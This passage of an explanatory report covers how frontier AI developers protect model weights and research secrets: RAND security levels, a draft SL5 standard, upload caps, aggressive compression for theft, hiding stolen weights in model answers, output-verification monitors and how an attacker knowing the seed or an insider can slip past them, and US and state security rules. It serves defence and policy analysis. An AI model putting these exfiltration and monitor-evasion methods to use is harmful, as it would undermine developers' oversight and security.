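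The list of techniques has the best support. RAND looked for real attacks that used each one and found evidence for the vast majority, though for a few it relied on several experts who said that secret cases exist. The scores have weaker support because most experts commented on only a minority of the techniques, and RAND settled on a "center of mass" of their opinions instead of a strict average. The experts broadly agreed about ordinary hacking and about weak attackers, but their views differed much more on physical break-ins, supply chains, human intelligence and the capabilities of states, the areas that matter most for theft by a foreign adversary.

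RAND used the scores to assign measures to levels. For example, if a technique scored above 1 for OC4 but not for OC3, RAND put the defence against it in SL4. It then adjusted each list in consultation with the experts, who largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and mostly argued over details at SL3. At the highest levels, they disagreed about fundamentals. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

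RAND describes its lists of security measures as minimum requirements, so they are more useful for finding weaknesses than for proving that a developer is secure. A developer that lacks many SL3 measures is probably vulnerable to criminals, but having every SL4 measure is only modest evidence that a developer could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

Trials would provide better evidence. Nevo proposed quarterly "live-fire" exercises in which the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using unknown software flaws, physical intrusion and deception. A successful break-in would prove that a system falls short, while a failed one would show only that one team did not succeed in the time it had. Even so, exercises run by intelligence services would come much closer to an OC4 or OC5 attack than commercial testing could.

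### Can anyone certify a level?

RAND defines each security level by the class of attacker that the system can stop. An auditor can check whether a developer logs access to its weights or requires two people to approve a transfer, but a checklist of such measures can't establish which attackers the system would stop. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that judging which real systems meet them is difficult and even controversial.

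Gekker and colleagues still list protocols for auditing AI companies among the ten most important tasks in the field, and they rank specifications for the most demanding attack tests second for cost-effectiveness. Some authors have a commercial interest in the recommendation, but they are right that the work remains to be done. Without an agreed method, a statement that a company "is at SL3" is one assessor's opinion, and another competent assessor could disagree.

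### How AI hacking tools change the classes

RAND classes an operation as OC3 if it is comparable to the work of ten experienced professionals over several months. If one person with AI agents can match that, the operation is OC3, however little it costs.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that the newest models may already rival some of the most sophisticated attackers. It cites figures showing that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. It also reports a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks were doubling at least every four months, having previously doubled every eight months.

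In July 2026 a start-up called Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts, according to *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026). The hackers reportedly used Claude tools, reached OpenAI's internal code and proposed a harmless change to it to prove they had access. The case shows that a start-up can break into a leading AI developer without a state's resources. Because Hacktron's staff are security professionals, it does not show that amateurs could do the same with AI.

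AI helps less with states' other advantages. It can't give a criminal gang legal protection, control of a telephone network or an agent who has worked at a supplier for ten years. Small attackers will therefore probably move up a class in ordinary hacking well before they do so in espionage or physical operations. A shortage of skilled people partly limits states' OC4 operations, so the first effect for states may be that they can attack more targets because each hacker gets more done.

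Defenders have the same AI tools as attackers, but Nevo expects them to adopt AI more slowly because they have to test and approve changes before installing them. Even a well-run developer may struggle if attackers can exploit a new flaw within hours. RAND calls for "very frequent" software updates at SL3, but what counted as very frequent in 2024 may now be too slow.

### Protecting research secrets

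In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to algorithmic insights. They too relied on expert judgement, mainly from a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco with 20 participants, half of whom contributed remotely in their own time. They compared the experts' ratings of attackers' abilities with the experts' ratings of the defences, and used the gaps to adjust each level.

Most of their 44 techniques come from the list for weights, but six are specific to insights. These include talking to people who have left the company, drawing secrets out in conversation, watching a screen over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a finished model later reveals what it has learned about the company's methods. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems. A developer's own AI can also leak secrets.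 For example, a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might tell an engineer about a project they aren't supposed to know about.

The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same attacker classes. A developer needs suitable protection for its weights before it adds the measures for insights, because a stolen model can reveal how it was trained. The two levels need not match, so a company that thinks its weights are the more likely target could choose SL4 for them and ISL2 for its research.

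The main principle is compartmentalisation, which means giving people only the information their work requires and keeping complete descriptions in as few places as possible. A bribed employee or stolen laptop then exposes only part of the research. At ISL2 this is little more than the "need to know" rule common in business. ISL3 adds formal secrecy classifications, separate network segments and a programme against insider threats. At the top two levels, researchers undergo vetting to government standards and work in isolated facilities shielded against electronic eavesdropping. The company also splits its secrets among suppliers and restricts travel, remote work and outside communication.

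A model's architecture is hard to compartmentalise because many engineers need to know it to do their jobs. Compartmentalisation works better for a method that only a small team uses, or for a large training system that nobody could describe from memory.

Secrecy also slows research, because scientists can't help with problems their colleagues aren't allowed to mention. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the burden to be small at ISL1 and ISL2, noticeable at ISL3, and large enough at ISL4 and ISL5 to change how the whole company works. As a rough example, suppose a developer's secrets give it a six-month lead and strict secrecy slows its research by 20%. After three years it has lost about seven months of progress, more than the lead it was protecting. If the slowdown is only 5%, it loses less than two months, and the secrecy may well be worthwhile.

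The calculation leaves out harm to the public. A developer might accept a slower pace to protect a method that would make a dangerous ability easy to acquire. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to decide which insights are worth protecting.

### A draft standard for SL5

RAND's lists describe SL5 only in outline. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) began turning them into detailed requirements. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 whose technical side includes about 100 people from AI developers, government and data-centre companies. The group aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could adopt it within six months of deciding to. Another aim is a roadmap for reaching SL5, according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

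The March 2026 draft, version 0.1, covers only requirements that take years to prepare for, such as buildings, secure chips and a programme for vetting staff. It adds to NIST's catalogue of security controls, so the many high-security organisations that already use the catalogue can see which requirements are new.

Under the draft, a developer would build, train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. "Weight enclaves" inside this network would hold the weights and run only tested and digitally signed code. Researchers could experiment more freely elsewhere on the network, but could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave.

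The buildings would follow many of the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold their most sensitive secrets. They would have interlocking doors at every entrance, no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. At least two people with the highest of five internal clearances would have to be present at all times and escort everyone else, including repair staff.

Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager approves each facility. A developer could therefore declare its own building compliant, which would give a government little assurance that the weights are safe.

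Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting may not be good enough to catch a foreign agent, in which case companies would need government help or new legal powers. They also note that current tools can't reliably detect malicious material that a sophisticated attacker has hidden in training data, and that it is unclear whether any long-distance link between two secure sites can withstand an attack by a state. If none can, developers may be unable to train one model across several data centres without major changes to their methods.

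The draft is mainly for developers that use their best models internally to automate AI research. It does not solve the problem RAND identified in 2024 of how to reach SL5 with a model that serves customers online. The acknowledgements name security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI but state that this does not imply endorsement, so their participation does not commit either company to the standard.

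### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies "at or just below" SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below SL3, which is probably a simplification of the same report.

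The rating comes from anonymous sources, but it fits other estimates. *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed frontier developers at roughly SL3 in mid-2026. It credited Anthropic with one SL4 measure, which allows only approved programs to run, and with partial progress on another. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic has described itself as highly protected against most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies. Those attackers belong to OC3, so this description also corresponds to roughly SL3.

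Earlier, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimated that most developers were at SL2 or SL3 and that reaching SL5 might take five years of research. The leading companies may have improved since then, but the estimates can't show by how much because they don't share a method of assessment.

If the latest rating is right, a foreign state might be able to steal these companies' weights with a standard OC4 operation rather than a top-priority one. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The immediate gap is therefore between SL3 and SL4, even though most published standards work concerns SL5.

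Not everyone thinks a developer should close the gap by itself. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* considered SL3 appropriate for the models of its time, mainly to stop criminals from stealing and publishing the weights. It argued that full assurance would require SL5, but that a careful company that adopted SL5 unilaterally would fall behind less careful rivals. This argument has weakened as models have grown more capable, because a state now has more to gain from stealing one.

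The SL3 rating applies to weights, and the companies' research secrets may be less well protected. Hacktron is not reported to have reached OpenAI's weights, but it got into the internal code, where a spy would look for algorithmic insights.

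## Technical barriers to copying model weights

An intruder who breaks into a developer's network still has to get the weights out. Because a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, a developer can slow the theft by limiting how fast data leaves its servers. It can also let staff use the weights without giving them read access, protect the weights while the model runs, and check the model's answers for hidden stolen data. RAND's framework introduces such measures at SL3 and SL4.

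### Limits on outgoing data

The time needed to steal model weights is their size divided by the rate at which data can leave. If the weights fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the developer caps outgoing data at 10 megabits per second, copying them takes 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days. If the thief first compresses them sixteenfold, it takes about 28 hours.

The developer has to notice the theft and cut the connection within that time, so it can set the cap based on how long its security team needs. A developer that wants 30 days to catch a thief who compresses the weights sixteenfold needs a cap of about 0.4 megabits per second. Some state intruders have gone unnoticed for years, so a developer can rely on 30 days being enough only if the copying itself sets off an alarm.

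Ryan Greenblatt developed the idea in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research. A cap's main attraction is that it still holds even if the attacker controls every server behind it. Greenblatt imagined a data centre with a single entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves and several independent devices count the data on the outgoing cable. Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, estimated a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to defeat the building's physical security, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

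Anthropic had introduced such limits by May 2025. According to its *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company expected to lower them enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, which implies that they were not yet that low. In its fuller report, Anthropic described its security measures as protection against non-state attackers.

A developer can't cap outbound traffic below what its customers need. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day, which takes 93 megabits per second to send on average, and more at busy times. At that average rate, an attacker could copy out the 2 terabytes of weights in two days, or in three hours if the weights were compressed first. One commenter on the post gave a higher estimate of 1 to 10 terabytes of traffic per data centre per day.

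Another commenter objected that a thief who used the whole connection would cut off every customer, which somebody would surely notice. A careful thief would have to use the spare capacity the developer keeps for busy hours, or hide the weights inside ordinary answers. Spreading customers over many sites doesn't help much against an intruder who has reached all of them. With access to ten data centres, each with a 10-megabit cap, an intruder could copy out the uncompressed weights in less than two days.

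Developers can lower the cap by compressing their models' output. In Greenblatt's scheme, an inner data centre holds the valuable model, and an outer one holds a weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate. Both sites can run the weaker model, so the inner site needs very few bits to send text that the weaker model predicts well. The outer site reconstructs the full answer and sends it to the customer.

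Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of compression in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. On real chatbot conversations, a general-purpose model reduced the text to 18% of its original size, and versions adapted to particular subjects reduced it to 9%. At 9%, a terabyte of text a day fits under the 10-megabit cap, but with little spare capacity for busy hours. For maths and coding problems, asking the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible reduced the size to about 3%, but this changed the wording.

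In another experiment, Claude Haiku, a small model, asked the stronger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions about each problem, so only ten bits per problem had to leave the protected site. On the easier tests, Haiku then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that Opus could solve but Haiku had originally failed. On the harder tests, it solved 7% to 38%. But Haiku often did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the improvement came from extra thinking time. Customers who pay for the stronger model would be unlikely to accept this as a substitute.

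A cap of any size does not protect algorithmic insights, because a page of text about a training method crosses a 10-megabit connection in a few milliseconds. It also does not stop anyone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive. An intruder can also run the model on the developer's own chips without copying the weights, which Greenblatt considered less serious than theft but still dangerous.

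### How far a thief can compress the weights

Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, but usually no more than fourfold, because the compressed model has to work well immediately. A thief can compress a model further, accepting much more damage and repairing it later. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much smaller this makes the stolen file.

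They split each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of typical patterns, so the file had to store only the list and each match's position in it. They then compressed the remaining error the same way, up to four times. After unpacking the weights, they trained the model further to repair the damage from compression. They used 1 billion tokens for Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters originally trained on 7 trillion tokens, and 50 million for the larger Qwen2-7B.

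| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 7.9 times | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 13.9 times | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 27.6 times | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5.3 times | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7.1 times | 61.2% |
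| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 10.5 times | 48.5% |

Brown and colleagues describe the 1.15-bit result as sixteenfold compression, although it is closer to fourteenfold. The small model lost only 1.6 points at that level. The larger model was compressed less but lost 22 points, about half of its original margin over random guessing (25%). It also received a twentieth as much repair training as the small model, so the experiment can't show whether larger models are harder to compress or just need more repair.

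The paper also mentions compression of 100 times or more, based on Llama-3-70B. Brown and colleagues measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals but did not run full tests of the resulting model. All these ratios assume 16 bits per weight, but a developer may already store its model at 4. Going from 4 bits to 1.15 shrinks the file only about 3.5 times, so the 2-terabyte theft would take more than five days instead of 28 hours. Sixteenfold compression is a sensible pessimistic assumption for setting a cap, but nobody has demonstrated it on a frontier model.

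Brown and colleagues then estimated how long a theft might take if the defender inspected all outgoing traffic, forcing the thief to hide the weights in answers to fake customers. They assumed that the model had 1.8 trillion parameters, that the thief used up to 200,000 fake accounts a day, and that a tenth of each answer could carry stolen data. These assumptions give the following times.

| What each account receives per day | Time to steal the full weights | Time after 32-fold compression |
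|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| Also 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

A provider that sends video to its customers can therefore hardly use a cap to protect its weights unless it separates its systems. Brown and colleagues suggest putting the language model on its own servers, which would send only text to the machines that produce speech or video. The cap would then apply to that text.

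The thief's chance of success depends heavily on the risk of detection. Brown and colleagues assume that the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, so a thief who needs six months would succeed about 83% of the time. If the daily chance were 2%, the thief would succeed about 2% of the time. Customer checks could also slow the theft, even though it starts with an intrusion. If they limited the thief to 25,000 accounts, roughly the number Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, every duration in the table would be eight times longer.

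The study tested three defences, including a watermark. Another was to train the model so that its weights were less correlated with each other and therefore harder to compress. This made compression only 3% to 10% more difficult. If the compressed file grew by that much, the 28-hour theft would take at most about three hours longer.

The remaining defence was to rotate some of the weights mathematically at regular intervals. The model gives the same answers after each rotation, but pieces stolen at different times no longer fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief can use a standard matrix calculation to put the pieces into a common form. They then got a single layer working again with little effort, but recovering a whole model at once was much harder. The rotation might still add considerable work for a thief, though a state would have the resources to do it.

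### Using weights without reading them

In the SL5 draft from Thiergart and colleagues, the boundary of each "weight enclave" works like the narrow staff interface of SL3. Approved code can enter and the model's answers can leave, but hardware limits the outgoing rate. The draft assumes that the model is much larger than the output its users need, and calls for other controls where it isn't. The enclave could save outgoing capacity by deleting the model's reasoning and sending only the final answer.

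Developers sometimes have a legitimate reason to move the weights, such as opening a new data centre. The draft forbids direct network links between enclaves, so staff would have to carry any large transfer on encrypted drives. This removes a route for hackers but makes the transfer depend on the staff who carry the drives.

A narrow interface also fails if someone can combine permitted operations into a forbidden one. For example, a researcher allowed to inspect any single layer could eventually inspect them all. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent such combinations.

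Insiders who can raise the cap, approve new code and silence the alarm are even harder to stop, because they don't need to defeat these controls. The usual defence is to require two people for each such change, as Anthropic does for some actions and the SL5 draft does for critical operations on the most sensitive models. A foreign service would then have to recruit both people, or recruit one and steal the other's credentials.

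Weights also need protection while the model is running, because the chips can only use them unencrypted. Confidential computing provides some of this protection in hardware. The processor gives the developer proof that it is running approved software, encrypts data on its way to the AI chip, and prevents other programs from reading the protected memory. The cloud company that owns the machine should not be able to read that memory either.

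Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips do not encrypt model weights in the chips' own memory, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. The hardware controls which programs may read that memory, but an attacker with physical access might be able to tap it directly. Jain et al. put the delay added by confidential computing at about 10% to 20% and say that most commercial use of models runs without it.

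Thiergart and colleagues add that commercial confidential computing does not claim to stop physical attacks. Researchers have also published successful attacks on confidential-computing hardware. For now, confidential computing should work best against a dishonest employee of the cloud company or a hacker who controls the operating system. It offers much less protection against a state that has physical access to the machines. Better chips will take years to design, so the SL5 draft urges developers to approach manufacturers early. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth among AI security priorities and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

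Jain and colleagues offer a defence that needs no new hardware. It is meant to stop an attacker outside the developer's own system who obtains raw data from memory or from the connections between chips. The attacker might be another customer in the same data centre, someone controlling a neighbouring AI chip, or a person who has attached a probe. Ordinary software stores weights in long unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order, so the attacker can work out the model's structure from the raw data alone.

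CloakLM, their software, breaks up this pattern. It shuffles the weights within and between layers, scatters them across the chip's memory, and restricts the traffic through which an attacker could extract them. The developer's own programs keep a map for locating the weights. Jain and colleagues tested the system on Llama and Qwen models and describe its overhead as "negligible", with speed close to that of an unprotected model.

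The CloakLM paper acknowledges that the method does not stop an attacker who controls the operating system or the chip's basic software, or who can read the map of the weights' correct order. It therefore offers little protection once a foreign intelligence service has hacked the developer's servers. It is meant to make theft harder. An outsider who copies the whole memory still has all the weights, though in the wrong order, and a state can take as long as it likes to sort them.

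### Stolen data in ordinary answers

An attacker who controls a server can hide model weights in text that looks normal. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software uses random numbers to choose one. The attacker can instead choose plausible tokens that encode the weights, and an accomplice with a customer account can decode them from the text.

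*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes detecting weight theft by rechecking the model's answers. The developer records each request, the answer, and the seed that determined the random numbers used to generate it. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample of answers and checks whether the same seed produces the same tokens. Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the server can process all the tokens at once.

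Uncompromised servers running the same model on the same input can produce different outputs, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of addition. An attacker can hide stolen data in these differences. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that an attacker avoiding detection would be limited to less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity. Stealing a 1-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of one. Compressing the weights sixteenfold would cut that to about 12 days.

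The paper gives the false alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. The difference matters because the test is applied to each token. At 1%, an honest 500-token answer would set off about five false alarms, while at 0.01% only about one such answer in 20 would set off any.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, built an alarm that went off at the first token Rinberg and colleagues' test classed as dangerous. On sequences of 250 answers from four models, it gave false alarms on at least 98% of the honest sequences and missed every attack by an intruder who did not know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine the results for individual tokens, so the experiment shows only that the simplest way of using their test fails.

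The new method collects evidence over many answers. Honest mismatches mostly happen where two tokens were almost tied, so the method checks for mismatches where the choice was not close and compares their frequency with that in trusted traffic. The chance of it ever raising a false alarm stays below 1%, as long as future traffic resembles the traffic used to set it up. In tests, it caught every attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms.

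An attacker who knows the seed can restrict the changes to near-ties. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this attacker leaked 0.03 bits per token for 250 answers without setting off the alarm. That is too slow for most thefts of weights. Even after sixteenfold compression, leaking a 2-terabyte model would take about 33 trillion tokens, and 200,000 accounts that each received ten pages a day would need nearly 70 years to collect them. But leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, and the right key might decrypt a copy of the weights stored somewhere less secure.

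Both methods assume that the attacker has not reached the checking server or altered its records, and that the weights cannot leave by another route. An insider who runs the checking server could therefore bypass both methods. The methods also detect hidden data but do not block it unless the developer holds each answer until it passes the check.

### Identifying a stolen copy

The third defence that Brown and colleagues tested, the watermark, is meant to help after a theft. They made tiny changes to selected weights in one layer to encode the time and the server from which the copy came, so a developer who later found the model elsewhere could tell when and where it was taken. Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second, so a developer could give every server a different one.

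The watermark remained readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens, but Brown and colleagues did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A thief who followed the researchers' own recipe would compress the weights heavily and then retrain the model on about a billion tokens, which is much harsher than the watermark's training test.

Reading the mark also requires access to the suspect weights. A developer could check a model that someone had published or that police had seized from a criminal, but not one that a foreign intelligence service used only on its own computers.

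## Security duties in law and in company policy

Upload limits and weight enclaves protect a model only if the developer decides to pay for them. A government that doesn't want to leave that decision to the developer can impose four kinds of duty. It can require developers to describe their security, require that security to meet a set standard, require a licence before anyone transfers weights abroad, or require developers to report break-ins and thefts.

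Only a security standard directly requires a developer to keep intruders out. A developer can comply with a disclosure rule by accurately describing poor security, and a licensing rule doesn't prevent theft because thieves don't apply for licences. An incident report comes too late to protect the stolen weights, although it may help other developers. The main rules in December 2026 were as follows.

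| Rule | Kind of duty | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Describe security; report some incidents | State attorney general; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Describe security; report some incidents | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
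| EU AI Act | Meet a standard; report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US defence procurement law | Meet a standard, for suppliers only | The Pentagon, as the buyer | Mainly loss of business |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | Obtain a licence, with a security standard attached | BIS | None: BIS never enforced the rule and removed it in November 2026 |
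| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | None: participation is voluntary | Nobody | None |
| China's Announcement No. 48 | Limits on exporting weights | Nobody yet: it is a proposal | None yet |

### The American licence for weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced an export control on model weights, classified as 4E091, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The control covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS used training operations as a stand-in for ability because more computing power generally produces a better model, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

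BIS also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would divert its weights when they could download a better model. As the best open model improved, more closed models would therefore have become exempt.

A developer would have needed a licence to send covered weights to any other country. BIS would normally have approved applications for 18 partner countries, including Britain, Japan and Germany, and refused the rest. It justified this strictness by arguing that a terrorist group that got the weights once could keep the model's abilities for good, and that copies could spread anywhere. Companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country could have used an exception to store weights in most of the world without a licence if the site met a list of security conditions.

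The rule was narrower than the directive that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent to Anthropic in June 2026. It placed no new restrictions on customers who used a model through an API, and it let American companies' foreign employees work with the weights without a licence. But it was very broad in another respect, because it covered weights that foreign companies had trained abroad on chips under US export jurisdiction.

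The security conditions were much more specific than anything in current American law. A data centre had to meet the US government's requirements for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. The conditions banned windows in server areas and required tests in which people tried to get past the physical entry controls. Data centres also needed either guards on constant patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time.

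The Bureau of Industry and Security required operators to vet everyone who could enter the data centre unescorted. Operators had to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another arms-embargoed country. Former employees of ordinary companies from those countries could qualify after further checks on their remaining ties. These rules would have excluded someone who had worked openly for Chinese intelligence, but probably not an agent with a clean employment history.

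The weights had to be stored on dedicated devices that held no other organisation's data. The operator had to work out how fast each interface legitimately needed to send data and cap it at that rate. If someone could extract the weights within six months at that rate, the interface had to be limited to a few functions, such as running or fine-tuning the model.

For weights that fill 2 terabytes, the six-month threshold is a transfer rate of about 1 megabit per second. A busy chatbot service sends far more than that, so it would have needed the narrow interface. The rule did not mention compression, but a thief who compressed the weights sixteenfold could take them in six months at about 0.06 megabits per second. An operator that ignored compression might therefore have left a risky interface open.

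These conditions are closer to RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, than to the levels meant to stop states. The rule called for layered defences but did not specify how many layers a site needed or require operators to isolate the weights from outside networks. The conditions also did not apply to developers that exported nothing, however valuable their weights.

Operators had until January 2026 to meet the conditions on buildings, networks and staff. But in May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and American allies, according to Morrison Foerster. For the next 18 months the rule stayed in the regulations unenforced, which left companies unsure which parts still applied. BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026, in the rule that also restricted remote computing.

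In that rule, BIS named "algorithmic theft" as one way a hostile state could use advanced AI. Yet the rule repealed 4E091, the only American control written for model weights, without replacing it. BIS can still tell an individual company that it needs a licence, as it told Anthropic in June, but no general rule now requires a developer to seek one before moving a frontier model's weights abroad. Nobody ever had to comply with 4E091, so its security conditions were never tested in practice.

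### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

The federal government has mostly asked developers for voluntary security commitments. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights and to treat those weights as core intellectual property. The commitments, which President Biden's staff negotiated, set no minimum level of protection.

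President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lists protection against theft by adversaries among its aims, but its provisions mainly concern what powerful models could do to other people's computers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may then choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may consult the government on who those partners should be.

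This arrangement's security requirements cover only the government's access. The order calls for confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk protections for that access, which is sensible because every organisation that gets early access gives spies another target. The White House did not ask developers to protect their own copies to any particular level.

The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing them. This limits only what officials can do under that section. Ten days later, Lutnick used export law to impose a licence requirement on two Anthropic models.

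Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They met the 1 August deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the government would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There are good reasons to classify a test of hacking abilities, but the reasons for keeping the terms of a voluntary agreement secret are less obvious. Outsiders can't tell whether the framework deals with stolen weights.

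At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting Trump. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plan has four points and relies on internal controls and independent audits. The audits could supply evidence that is now missing if the auditors examine security and publish enough for others to judge it. Because the commitment is "morally binding", a company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure, but not a fine.

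Congress has gone further for companies that sell to the armed forces. The defence authorisation act for 2026, signed in December 2025, instructs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to write it into procurement rules. The framework must cover risks from insiders, supply chains and tampering. The Pentagon can demand a great deal from suppliers that want its contracts, and it knows more than most buyers about foreign intelligence services. But a developer can avoid the duty by not selling to the Pentagon, and procurement rules may protect the military's copy of a model better than the developer's other copies.

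### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the main American law that mentions the security of model weights. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it places its fullest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company.

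SB 53 sets no minimum for that security. A company could comply by writing that it follows ordinary industry practice and then doing so. The law does require the company to keep to its published framework, and it bans materially false statements about doing so. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

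This gives companies an incentive to make vague promises. A developer that promises to limit outgoing data to a stated rate can be caught breaking the promise, while one that promises "appropriate" controls probably can't. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a negligible share for the largest developers.

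SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. They must describe in general terms what they removed and keep the full version for five years. The exemption is reasonable because a detailed plan of the defences would be very useful to an intruder, but the public sees only the redacted version. The law also sets up no routine inspections, so the attorney general is most likely to learn from an employee that a company isn't following its framework. The law protects some employees who report serious dangers.

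The reporting duty has a larger gap. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but theft of weights qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and quietly used it to write better hacking tools, the developer would probably not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident, even though governments fear this kind of theft most.

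New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version required protections that took account of "sophisticated actors" and made the theft of weights reportable if it gave evidence of an increased risk of serious harm, even if no one had yet been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The agreed version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's.

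Both laws could be short-lived. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported in June that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would set up a federal system of AI governance and temporarily override certain state AI laws. The Justice Department had already joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, which suggested that the administration was willing to challenge state AI laws in court too.

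Companies listed on an American stock exchange must also follow a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that requires them to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The rule makes an exception if the attorney general finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. The theft of a flagship model might well be material for Meta or for Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. But the rule exists for shareholders, and a company as large as Alphabet could conclude that losing one model's weights would not affect its share price.

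### The European standard and the Chinese proposal

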